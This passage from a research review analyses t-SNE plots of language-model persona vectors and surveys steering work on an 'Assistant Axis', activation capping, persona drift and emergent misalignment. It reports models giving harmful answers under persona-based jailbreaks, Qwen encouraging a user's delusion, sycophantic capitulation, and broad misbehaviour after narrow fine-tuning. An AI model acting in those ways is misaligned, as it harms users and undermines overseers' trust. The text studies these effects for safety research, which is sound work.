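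Arora and colleagues proved that even if two Gaussian clusters have the same centre, t-SNE gathers most of the narrower one into a visible cluster when the other is at least 1.5 times as wide. A separate cluster in a plot could therefore represent a persona whose answers vary less than the others' but have the same average.

These guarantees don't apply directly to a typical plot of a few hundred personas. Arora and colleagues' theorem needs an exaggeration factor much larger than $k^2 \sqrt{n} \ln n$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, and much smaller than $n$, the number of points. For two clusters among 463 points, the factor would have to be much larger than about 530 and much smaller than 463, which is impossible. The usual factor is 12. t-SNE may well work outside these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also covers only the layout at the end of early exaggeration,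 and Li and Mossel found in simulations that the final layout looks quite different. Haridas and Murray cite a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in several real data sets at any perplexity tried.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The guarantees are that clear clusters in the data produce clear clusters in the plot. People who look at a plot need to infer the clusters in the data from those they see, but Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that however distinct the clusters in a t-SNE plot are, data with barely separated clusters could have produced it.

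The proof rests on one line of algebra. If $C$ is added to every squared distance, then

$$\frac{e^{-(\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(\|x_i - x_k\|^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

The constant cancels. This holds for every width, so the software also picks the same widths for a given perplexity.

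Suppose two groups have ten points each. Squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between groups, and the Gaussian width is 1, which gives a perplexity of about 9.9. The table shows the effect of adding 100 to every squared distance.

| | Original | With 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within and between groups | 1 and 9 | 101 and 109 |
| Distance within and between groups | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
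| Ratio of the distances | 1:3 | 1:1.04 |
| Probability of each neighbour in the same group | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Probability of each neighbour in the other group | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The silhouette score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$ averaged over all points, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means perfect clusters and 0 means none. By this measure the second data set has almost no clusters, but its probabilities are identical to those of the first, so t-SNE draws exactly the same plot from the same starting positions.

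Such data always exist if there are enough dimensions. We can construct them by moving each point $\sqrt{C/2}$ along its own new direction, perpendicular to the original data and to the other new directions. Each point in a pair then adds $C/2$ to the squared distance between them, for a total increase of $C$. A space of 4,096 dimensions has more than enough directions to do this for a few hundred personas.

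In their general theorem, Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set with clusters, there is another with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. They built one from real data on 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. The result concerns how strong clusters are rather than whether they exist, because the clusters in the second data set are faint but real, and the order of all the distances is unchanged. False clusters, like the pieces of the broken line, are a separate problem.

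UMAP has nearly the same limitation, because it subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. This exactly cancels a constant added to plain distances and approximately cancels one added to squared distances. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the weakened cell data, it drew much the same clusters in different places. If the data is first reduced with PCA, as is common, the constant no longer cancels exactly in t-SNE either, but data with very different cluster strengths still gave similar plots.

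As the constant grows, all the distances become nearly equal and tiny differences determine the plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got very different plots. Li and Mossel proved that if the points are exactly equidistant, the layout with the lowest loss puts them all in one spot. The same happens with any data if the perplexity is at least $n - 1$, because all neighbours then become equally likely. For 21 personas, that threshold is 20, well inside the suggested range of 5 to 50.

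### Why noise adds a constant

Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect as adding a constant to every squared distance. As in the earlier example with 1,000 directions, noise of variance $s^2$ in each of $m$ directions adds $2ms^2$ to the expected squared distance between any two points, because each point contributes $ms^2$. The actual amount varies by about $s^2\sqrt{8m}$, which grows much more slowly than $m$. With 5,000 directions and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, the noise adds 100 to every squared distance, give or take 2. Squared distances of 1 and 9 become roughly 101 and 109, as in the table. Arora and colleagues use the same fact to show that t-SNE can separate Gaussian clusters whose centres are close together.

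Ignoring the constant is an advantage if the constant comes from noise. Bergam and colleagues plotted two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the plots looked much the same even as the distances between points became more equal. They acknowledge that ignoring the constant may help filter out noise.

The constant can also come from real differences between personas. If each persona differs from all the others in its own way, this adds private directions just as noise does. A judge and a lawyer could then be almost as far from each other as either is from a ghost, and t-SNE would still draw them side by side, with the ghost on the other side of the plot. The plot alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the judge and lawyer are nearly the same apart from noise, but comparing the actual distances from two independent sets of answers could.

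### Central points and outliers

The constant cancels only if it is the same for all pairs. A point with more noise than the rest is further from all the others, and a point with less noise is closer to them. In extreme cases, a single point can ruin a plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly, and then added one point at the overall mean. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two sampled points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the mean. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot. The PCA plot barely changed. One such point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, though several could change UMAP's clusters considerably.

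This could happen with persona vectors if a plot includes an average of the others, or if some vectors come from many more answers than the rest. Bergam and colleagues found a milder version in real text data. They represented 2,225 BBC news articles as vectors from a language model and added 220 points made by averaging, which halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot.

By contrast, t-SNE pulls in points that are far from all others. A point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however remote it is, so it must have neighbours on the plane too. Bergam and colleagues measured an outlier by the width of the gap between it and the rest of the points, divided by the diameter of the rest. They proved that in a large t-SNE plot this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, whatever it was in the data, and in practice it rarely passed 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them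 fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters. A persona unlike any other would probably appear at the edge of a group or inside it, and the plot wouldn't show that it was unusual.

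## What t-SNE plots of personas have been used to show

Some researchers have offered t-SNE plots of personas as evidence that a model arranges them in a meaningful structure, and others have taken overlapping points as evidence that the model hardly distinguishes them. Neither conclusion follows from a plot alone. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found a similar problem outside persona research, where researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots made with methods that don't preserve them.

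### Twenty groups of personality traits

In an early example, *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) used 1,500 varied prompts to compute vectors for 179 traits at layer 18 of an uncensored Llama 3 8B. Each vector is the average activation under a system prompt that describes the trait, minus the average under a neutral prompt. They sorted the vectors into 20 groups with k-means clustering and coloured a t-SNE plot by group. They called the groups "compelling" evidence of how the model organises personality.

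K-means starts with 20 centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Allbert and colleagues ran it on the original 4,096 coordinates, which was better than clustering the plotted points because t-SNE's distortions can't affect the groups. But k-means returns 20 groups even from data with no gaps. If 2,000 points are spaced evenly along a line, it cuts the line into 20 equal segments, which would get a respectable silhouette score of about 0.5.

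Colouring the points by k-means cluster doesn't provide independent evidence that the groups are real, because k-means and t-SNE both use the distances between the same vectors. Points of one colour will mostly land near each other even if k-means has divided a continuous cloud arbitrarily.

Allbert and colleagues don't explain why they chose 20 groups. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) clustered text embeddings of 2,818 personality adjectives into six groups, a number chosen by comparing silhouette scores for 2 to 10 groups. This is a more principled way to choose a number, but it can't reveal that there are no separate groups, because a silhouette score is defined only for two or more.

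Many of the 20 groups make sense. One contains "introverted", "loner", "reserved" and "solitary", and another contains 14 traits such as "sadistic" and "violent". Random vectors would not produce groups like these, so the distances carry some information about meaning. Part of the grouping is easy because the list includes near-duplicates such as "adventurous" and "adventurous spirit". The wording of the answers could also explain some of the grouping.

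The boundaries between groups are less convincing. "Homebody" is in the same group as "outgoing" and "sociable", perhaps because the model wrote cheerfully in all three cases. "Vengeful" is in the group with "violent", while its near-synonym "vindictive" is in another group with "arrogant" and "stubborn". K-means would produce splits like this if it divided a region where traits vary gradually.

Allbert and colleagues also looked for the traits closest to the violent group, which they thought might be precursors of harmful behaviour. They measured closeness after reducing the data with each of three methods:

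| Method | Five closest traits, nearest first |
|---|---|
| PCA | competitive, confident, determined, bold, tenacious |
| t-SNE | vindictive, machiavellian, independent, manipulative, self-centered |
| UMAP | neurotic, machiavellian, manipulative, vindictive, schizotypal |

They describe these traits as consistently the closest, but the PCA list shares no traits with the other two. Whether "confident" or "manipulative" looks suspect depends on the method. Measuring the distances between the original vectors would have given a single list without any plot.

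### An encoder trained to separate characters

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that a t-SNE plot "confirms that personality manifolds are distinct and continuous". (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly with many dimensions.) The plot has 1,000 points, each coloured by the character's score for openness, one of the Big Five traits.

These points are not ordinary activations. They come from an encoder that Wang built from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, by training its last four layers together with two added output modules. The paper's abstract calls the base model frozen, but this is true only of the first 20 layers. Training minimised a sum of three terms:

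$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{Orth}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Orth}} = \|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

The InfoNCE term pulls together passages from the same character and pushes apart passages from different ones. The MSE term penalises errors in predicting each character's Big Five scores. In the last term, the columns of $W$ are the five directions from which the encoder reads those scores, and the penalty is zero only if they are perpendicular and have length 1.

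Training therefore rewarded the encoder for separating characters and for placing those with similar openness scores where a linear readout would give similar values. If training succeeded, one would expect the plot to show distinct groups and a gradual change of colour, however the original model arranged its personas. The plot is reasonable evidence that an encoder can learn to extract this information from text. Learning about Qwen's own geometry would require the same measurements on the activations before training.

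Wang calls the orthogonality of personality traits the most significant discovery and cites the plot as support. But t-SNE doesn't preserve angles, and five mutually perpendicular directions can't fit on a plane. The plot is also coloured by only one trait, so it can't show how two traits relate. The cosine similarities between the trait directions would measure orthogonality directly, although this encoder's training penalty pushes them towards zero.

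Traits can be correlated even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose three characters have openness and extraversion scores of (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). The axes are perpendicular, but anyone who knows a character's openness also knows its extraversion. Wang also concludes that personality is geometrically distinct from the model's reasoning circuits, but the plot contains no points that represent reasoning.

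The claim about continuity has a similar weakness. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Im and colleagues, which concluded that t-SNE is well suited to revealing clusters but usually fails to reveal manifold structure. A gradual change of colour means that neighbouring points have similar openness scores, but it doesn't establish that they lie on one smooth surface.

Wang also reports a mean squared error of 0.0113 in predicting the scores and interprets it as about 99% accuracy. The square root of 0.0113 is 0.106, so a typical prediction misses by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether this is good depends on how much the scores vary. Always guessing the average score gives an error equal to the variance of the scores, so the share of the variance that the encoder explains is

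$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0113}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

The share of variance the encoder explains depends on the standard deviation of the scores, which Wang does not report. The encoder would explain 87% of the variance if the standard deviation were 0.3, half if it were 0.15, and only 7% if it were 0.11.

The "ground truth" scores were generated by another language model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, from each character's profile, so the error measures agreement with that model. Wang calls the 1,000 validation samples held out but doesn't specify whether they come from new characters. If they don't, the encoder could identify characters from the training data and reproduce their scores.

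### Overlap as evidence against a difference

Overlapping points in a t-SNE plot don't show that a model fails to distinguish its personas. In *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations*, Chen, Karaduman and Kuang (2025) had language models manage a simulated home battery for 20 days while playing a logical "Thinker", a practical "Realist" or an intuitive "Feeler". Each day the model decided whether to buy or sell energy and briefly explained why. The researchers turned the explanations into vectors with a separate text model and plotted them with t-SNE. The personas were fairly distinct for OpenAI's o1-preview but overlapped for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini. The researchers took the overlap as a sign that those two models were worse at differentiating personas.

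The models' decisions suggest otherwise, since Chen and colleagues report that the Thinker consistently earned the most and the Feeler the least. The explanations all discuss the same battery and prices, so the text model may place them close together regardless of persona. The plot also isn't evidence about activations inside DeepSeek-R1, because the vectors came from a different model.

In *Semantic Flow Regularization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to write in nine personas and plotted its activation at the third token of each reply. The plot covers ten questions answered in every persona, for 90 points in total. After standard training, the personas overlapped heavily, and the researchers concluded that the persona was only weakly present in the model's representation.

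Their own measurements don't support "weakly". They compared how much the activations varied between questions with how much they varied between personas:

$$\frac{\text{variance across questions, with the persona fixed}}{\text{variance across personas, with the question fixed}} = 0.8052$$

The variance in activations was thus about 24% larger across personas than across questions. A judge model rated how strongly the replies expressed the intended persona, and the average score was 4.24 out of 5.

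Personas can overlap in a t-SNE plot and still be easy to identify from the activations. Suppose nine personas each answer the same ten questions, and each activation is the sum of a persona part and a question part, which lie in perpendicular directions. If the variance is 1 across questions and 1.24 across personas, the average squared distance is 2 between answers from the same persona, about 2.5 between answers to the same question, and about 4.5 between answers that share neither. A linear probe could identify the persona perfectly by ignoring the question part. But each of the 90 points has nine close neighbours with the same persona and eight almost equally close ones with the same question. t-SNE cannot keep all of these neighbours together on a plane, so it may well mix the personas.

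Having only ten points per persona makes this worse. At a perplexity of 30, well within the usual range, each point has about 30 effective neighbours, but at most nine of them can share its persona.

Peng and colleagues have better evidence for their main claim, that a new training method separates the personas more. The method lowered the ratio from 0.805 to 0.599, and replies in different personas shared fewer phrases. However, they measured seven positions, and the plot uses the one where the two methods differed most. By the fortieth token, the ratio was about 1.10 with either method.

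Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ORPP*, also plotted activations for difficult science questions with and without a role-playing prompt. The two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in the middle layers. In the deepest layers, some points were "completely intertwined", which the researchers describe as the two states merging. The plots can't show whether the model had lost the distinction. The last layers prepare the next token, which may often be the same with and without a role, so the distinction could remain but contribute less to the distances between points.

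The separation in the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because a role-playing prompt adds text and any added text changes the activations. Duan and colleagues could have controlled for this by adding an unrelated instruction of the same length.

Overlap can also come from having too few points. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), a t-SNE plot of words in different sentence roles separated the roles poorly when each group was small. Clear groups appeared after the researchers added more points, but they generated the new points by moving outwards from existing ones and keeping those that still had the same label, which could itself have created dense groups.

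The direct way to test whether a model's activations distinguish personas is to train a probe and try it on new conversations. Sun and colleagues found that a probe could identify personas in Qwen fairly well, even though nearest neighbours did little better than chance. A plot that preserved those neighbours faithfully would have shown the personas almost completely mixed. Linear probes can also miss differences between personas. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* found that nonlinear classifiers could still detect personas after linear ones had fallen to chance.

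### How to test a plot

The following checks would catch most of these problems:

1. State what the points represent, how they were computed and which settings produced the plot.
2. Measure separation in the original space.
3. Repeat the measurement with shuffled labels.
4. Run the whole analysis on structureless data with the same covariance.
5. Redraw the plot with several seeds and perplexities.
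6. Test the groups on held-out prompts.
7. Draw a PCA plot alongside, and train a probe if the personas overlap.

The first check matters because plots of "personas" can show different things. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) plotted language models' scores on a clinical personality questionnaire. The points clustered by model family, which the researchers took as support for the test's validity. But habits in answering questionnaires could produce the same clusters. Falcon-7B Instruct, for example, answered "true" 96% of the time.

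*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) reports its settings well. It compares activations before and after an edit intended to remove personas such as "evil" from a Llama model. The researchers reduced all 5,000 activations to 50 principal components, which kept 89% of the variance, and then fitted UMAP once to the full set so that positions before and after the edit are comparable. They report using 30 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0.1 and a fixed seed. After the edit, activations for "evil" prompts moved closer to those for matched comparison prompts. Rerunning UMAP with other seeds would test whether this pattern is stable, and training a probe would test whether the persona is still detectable.

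*Back in Style* (2026) provides a measure for the second check. For each persona, it takes the average similarity among that persona's conversations and subtracts their average similarity to other personas' conversations. All the conversations are about customer service, so the raw similarities are all high and only the difference is informative. The study applies this measure to text, but the same calculation works for activations.

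Shuffling the persona labels shows how large a difference would arise by chance. The labels should be shuffled only among answers to the same question, so that differences between questions don't count as differences between personas. If personas had no effect, the real value would exceed the values from all 999 shuffles only one time in 1,000.

Shuffling isn't a valid control for groups that k-means found in the same data. K-means chooses compact groups, so they would be more compact than shuffled ones even if the data were pure noise. Allbert and colleagues used a control with the same flaw elsewhere in their study. They selected the traits that best reconstructed the other vectors and showed that these did better than random sets of traits, but this would also happen with noise.

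Structureless data provides a fairer comparison. Let the rows of $X$ be $N$ persona vectors after centring, and let $G$ be an $N \times N$ matrix of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Then the rows of

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\, G X$$

are random vectors with the same expected covariance as the real ones, but without separate clusters. The researcher then applies k-means and t-SNE to $Y$ with the same settings. If the 20 groups in $Y$ have similar silhouette scores and look just as distinct, the original plot is no evidence of clusters. It is best to remove near-duplicates such as "adventurous spirit" first, since a few close pairs could make the real data look more clustered than $Y$. For 179 vectors, all of this would take minutes.

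A reasonable range for the fifth check would be five seeds at each of four perplexities, such as 5, 15, 30 and 50, with both random and PCA starting positions. Groups that appear in only some of the plots are probably artifacts of the layout, and even those that appear in all of them can be much weaker than they look, because t-SNE exaggerates clusters consistently across settings.

Researchers can use held-out prompts to test whether the groups depend on particular questions. They compute each persona's vector twice, from separate sets of questions, find groups in the first set of vectors, and check whether each vector in the second set is closest to the centre of its persona's group. An encoder like Wang's also needs testing on characters it wasn't trained on.

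PCA is useful alongside t-SNE because projecting onto principal components can shrink distances but never increase them, so two groups 5 units apart on a PCA plot are at least 5 units apart in the original space. In *DPN-LE* (2026), PCA plots separate activations for high and low levels of each Big Five trait from layer 12 onwards in Llama-3-8B and from layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B. The gaps in these samples therefore also exist in the original space, although new prompts are needed to show that they generalise. PCA can also hide clusters, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* describes it as less suitable than t-SNE or UMAP for finding them. When the plots disagree, conclusions should rest on measurements in the original space.

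A t-SNE plot that passes these checks can support one of the six claims about persona geometry, that personas form clusters. Most of the evidence then comes from the checks, while the plot helps readers see which personas belong together. If the points are individual answers and the groups match the personas on new questions, the personas can also be told apart. The plot can't show that personas vary along few dimensions, because it has two dimensions whatever the data. It also can't show that one axis dominates, because its own axes have no meaning; Lu and colleagues based that claim on PCA. Nor can it distinguish a flat space from a curved one, because t-SNE can bend or break a straight line. Testing whether the model uses the arrangement to produce its behaviour requires experiments that change the activations.

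## What steering and training show about the geometry

A probe can find a direction that barely affects what a model writes. For example, it might detect traces of a pirate prompt that later layers don't use. Researchers can test whether a direction affects the output by changing the activations along it.

### Adding and removing a direction

Adding a vector tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction by deleting each activation's component along it, as iterative nullspace projection does. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies ablation to the tendency to give in when a user pushes back. Models of at least 7 billion parameters had a usable direction, but ablating it removed only about a quarter of the behaviour, so most capitulation must depend on something other than that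 direction. In contrast, ablating a single direction removes most refusal behaviour.

Steering can also produce an effect that a direction rarely has when the model runs normally. Danilov and colleagues steered with features linked to storytelling, including some that were almost inactive when the model answered as the assistant. Steering with these still moved the model's activations along an axis between the assistant and role-played personas.

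### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues added multiples of the Assistant Axis to the activations at every token in a middle layer. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher and debugger, which models normally play while still describing themselves as an AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?" and had a judge model decide who seemed to be answering.

Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity, but the kind of identity varied by model. Llama did so most often, and its identities were evenly split between humans and nonhuman characters (with names like "Echo"). Gemma's new identities were rarely human. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human. When playing an economist, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

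Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into a mystical, theatrical voice. Lu and colleagues interpret the differences between models as a sign that each has a different average persona at the far end of the axis. Strong steering may instead move activations beyond those of any role the model has played. If so, the theatrical voice is weak evidence about how ordinary roles are arranged.

Lu and colleagues found that steering models towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used 1,100 jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona likely to comply. Without steering, these produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received the harmful question alone. Steered models usually avoided harmful answers without refusing outright. For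 instance, when Llama was told to act as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

Yoo and colleagues saw the same effect in Qwen with a different jailbreak in nine languages. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of harmful assistance from 51% to 23%, while steering away from it raised the rate to 58%. Steering away along a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering away along the English axis, even though the axes often point in quite different directions. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector has exactly the right direction.

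Potertì and colleagues tested their occupational role vectors by adding them while models answered benchmark questions and, in separate runs, ablating them. Adding a vector could improve scores in the matching field, but it sometimes also improved scores in unrelated fields. The vectors clearly affect behaviour, but a "chemist" vector that improves scores in other subjects may partly represent something general, such as a careful way of answering exam questions. The researchers also chose each vector's layer and token position by benchmark score, which favours combinations that did well by luck.

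### Steering base models

Lu and colleagues also took the axis from two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the corresponding base models. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength.

Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits much from helpful human characters in the pretraining data and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

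This is better evidence for an origin in pretraining than the comparison of principal components in base and instruct Gemma, because the base models wrote their own text. It shows that the axis already affected related traits before post-training, but not that it was already the main way roles differed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the axis isn't clearly the main difference even after post-training.

### Persona drift

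A model's position along the axis can also change during a conversation without any steering, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models tested stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same whichever model played the user.

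Most of the drift seems to depend on what the user has just said. Using only the text of the user's latest message, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position during its reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

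Coding sessions may be more prone to drift when they are longer. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a real coding session of 1,242 turns, cut off at several different points, and then asked them unrelated questions. Of these models, 17 answered noticeably less like an assistant than they did after meaningless text of the same length. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The study didn't measure activations, so it doesn't show whether this change lies along the Assistant Axis.

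Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position along the axis predicts harmful answers. They gave models 2,750 openings, each combining one of the 275 roles with a harmless question, and recorded the model's position during its reply. They then continued from each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, one per conversation. The further a role moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers.

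A correlation of that size means that position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in harmfulness. Part of the rest arises because distance from the assistant indicates that the model has taken on another character, but not which one. The angel and the demon, for example, lie about equally far from the assistant, so whatever makes the demon more harmful must be in directions perpendicular to the axis or in parts of the model that these activations don't capture.

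### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose the threshold is 5. An activation with a projection of 3 gives $\min(-2, 0) = -2$, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. An activation with a projection of 7 gives $\min(2, 0) = 0$, so it doesn't change. The component perpendicular to the axis stays the same in both cases, although later layers may respond differently to a changed activation.

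The best results came from capping activations in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in the role-playing data, which they describe as close to the assistant's average. The assistant lies at one end of the axis, so they are probably counting percentiles from that end.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so it probably doesn't work by damaging the model generally. But a jailbreak that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed about 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on results on these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well capping works.

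Capping also helped in conversations that went wrong gradually. In one, a simulated user believed they had awakened an AI, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and didn't encourage the delusion.

A threshold that suits one language may not suit another. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default activations were above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages they tested. Capping would therefore alter the assistant in those languages even when it had not drifted.

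Some changes in behaviour also survive capping. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that described AI users as mostly wanting either to help others or to exploit them. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users became distrustful of people. In a game where the other player could return some of the money it sent, this copy sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploitation but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training had moved the copies along the Assistant Axis, but capping that drift left the differences in beliefs and trust largely intact, so the drift didn't explain most of the change in how they treated people.

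### How trait directions form during training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed trait vectors at 17 points in OLMo-3's pretraining and found that they changed most at the beginning and then settled. The content of the traits also changed as pretraining went on. The model's "evil" answers included more sadism, and its sycophantic answers became less evasive about problems with the user's views.

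The earliest vectors can steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors is only about 0.3, so about 91% of their squared length is perpendicular to the final vectors. The parallel part may be enough to produce the steering effect, since 0.3 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Alternatively, the perpendicular part may affect the trait through a different mechanism. Steering with each part separately would distinguish these explanations.

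Moskvoretskii and colleagues also plotted the vectors with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between all points, not just neighbours. "Evil" and "impolite" followed parallel paths across the plot, and the researchers suggest that the model's representations of the two may be intertwined. The "sycophantic" vector stayed near its starting point, so a general change in the model's activations probably doesn't explain the parallel movement.

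Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked but did not erase them. Training on example conversations weakened only the "impolite" vector. The "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference.

The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were mostly similar. However, "evil" vectors taken before the model had been pretrained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so early directions don't always remain usable. Results for four traits also aren't enough to establish when the wider arrangement of roles forms.

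### How fine-tuning moves the roles

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This could appear in persona space in at least two ways. Every role could move in the same direction, or the default assistant could move relative to the other roles.

Let $d$ be the default activation and $\bar r$ the average role vector before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the roles by $s$ on average, and the default by $s + \delta$, the new Assistant Axis is

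$$(d + s + \delta) - (\bar r + s) = (d - \bar r) + \delta$$

The common shift $s$ cancels. If every role moves by exactly $s$, the principal components and the distances between roles also stay the same, so a map of the centred role vectors would not change. The model's behaviour could still change in every role, because later layers receive different activations. The extra shift $\delta$ does change the map, because it moves the model's usual character relative to the others, for example towards the villains.

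Preliminary experiments on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models suggest that fine-tuning shifts roles together and also moves the assistant relative to the other roles. In models with emergent misalignment, one common shift accounted for most of the movement across 48 to 200 roles. The same kind of shift appeared in a model that stayed well behaved after narrow fine-tuning, so the shift alone isn't a sign of misalignment. Within each model family, however, misalignment was more common the further the assistant had moved from its original end of the axis relative to the other roles.

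Subtracting the common shift while the model generated text reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama. Each family had three to five fine-tuned models, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test. The researchers also caution that these measurements may not distinguish a change in all characters from a change in which character the model adopts. Role-playing prompts add context, and fine-tuning may change how the model responds to it.

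The roles also became more spread out across dimensions, with the participation ratio rising in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* instead reports a fall at the final layer of its model. The two results come from different models, personas and layers, so it is not yet clear how misalignment changes the dimension of persona space.

### Could a persona count as a mind?

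Beckmann and Butlin use this research to ask which part of a language model, if any, could count as a mind. The answer matters for AI welfare, because protecting an AI system's interests requires knowing whose interests they are. One candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add two others:

- On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active within a conversation. If the assistant gives way to a very different persona, a new mind replaces the old one.
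- On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona. The same mind returns whenever that persona does, even in another conversation.

Their argument uses three hypotheses about geometry: that trait vectors act as switches that change behaviour in almost every context, that personas vary along few dimensions, and that persona space contains separate regions that the model tends to enter and does not easily leave. They consider the evidence for the switches good, because training on insecure code can hardly have taught a model evil answers about medicine or dinner guests, so it must have activated something already in the model.

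The model-persona view depends on the separate regions, because if each character blended gradually into the next, we would have no principled way to say that two conversations contain the same persona. The instance-persona view needs only some way to tell a switch to a different mind from a change of mood in the same mind, and boundaries between regions are one option.

Low dimensionality doesn't establish those boundaries, since a smooth cloud of personas can also have few dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin propose three candidate regions: the assistant, an "evil" persona, and "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious characters some users report. For the evil region, they cite a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues in which training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports moved models in very similar directions, though this doesn't show that the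 models ended up in the same region.

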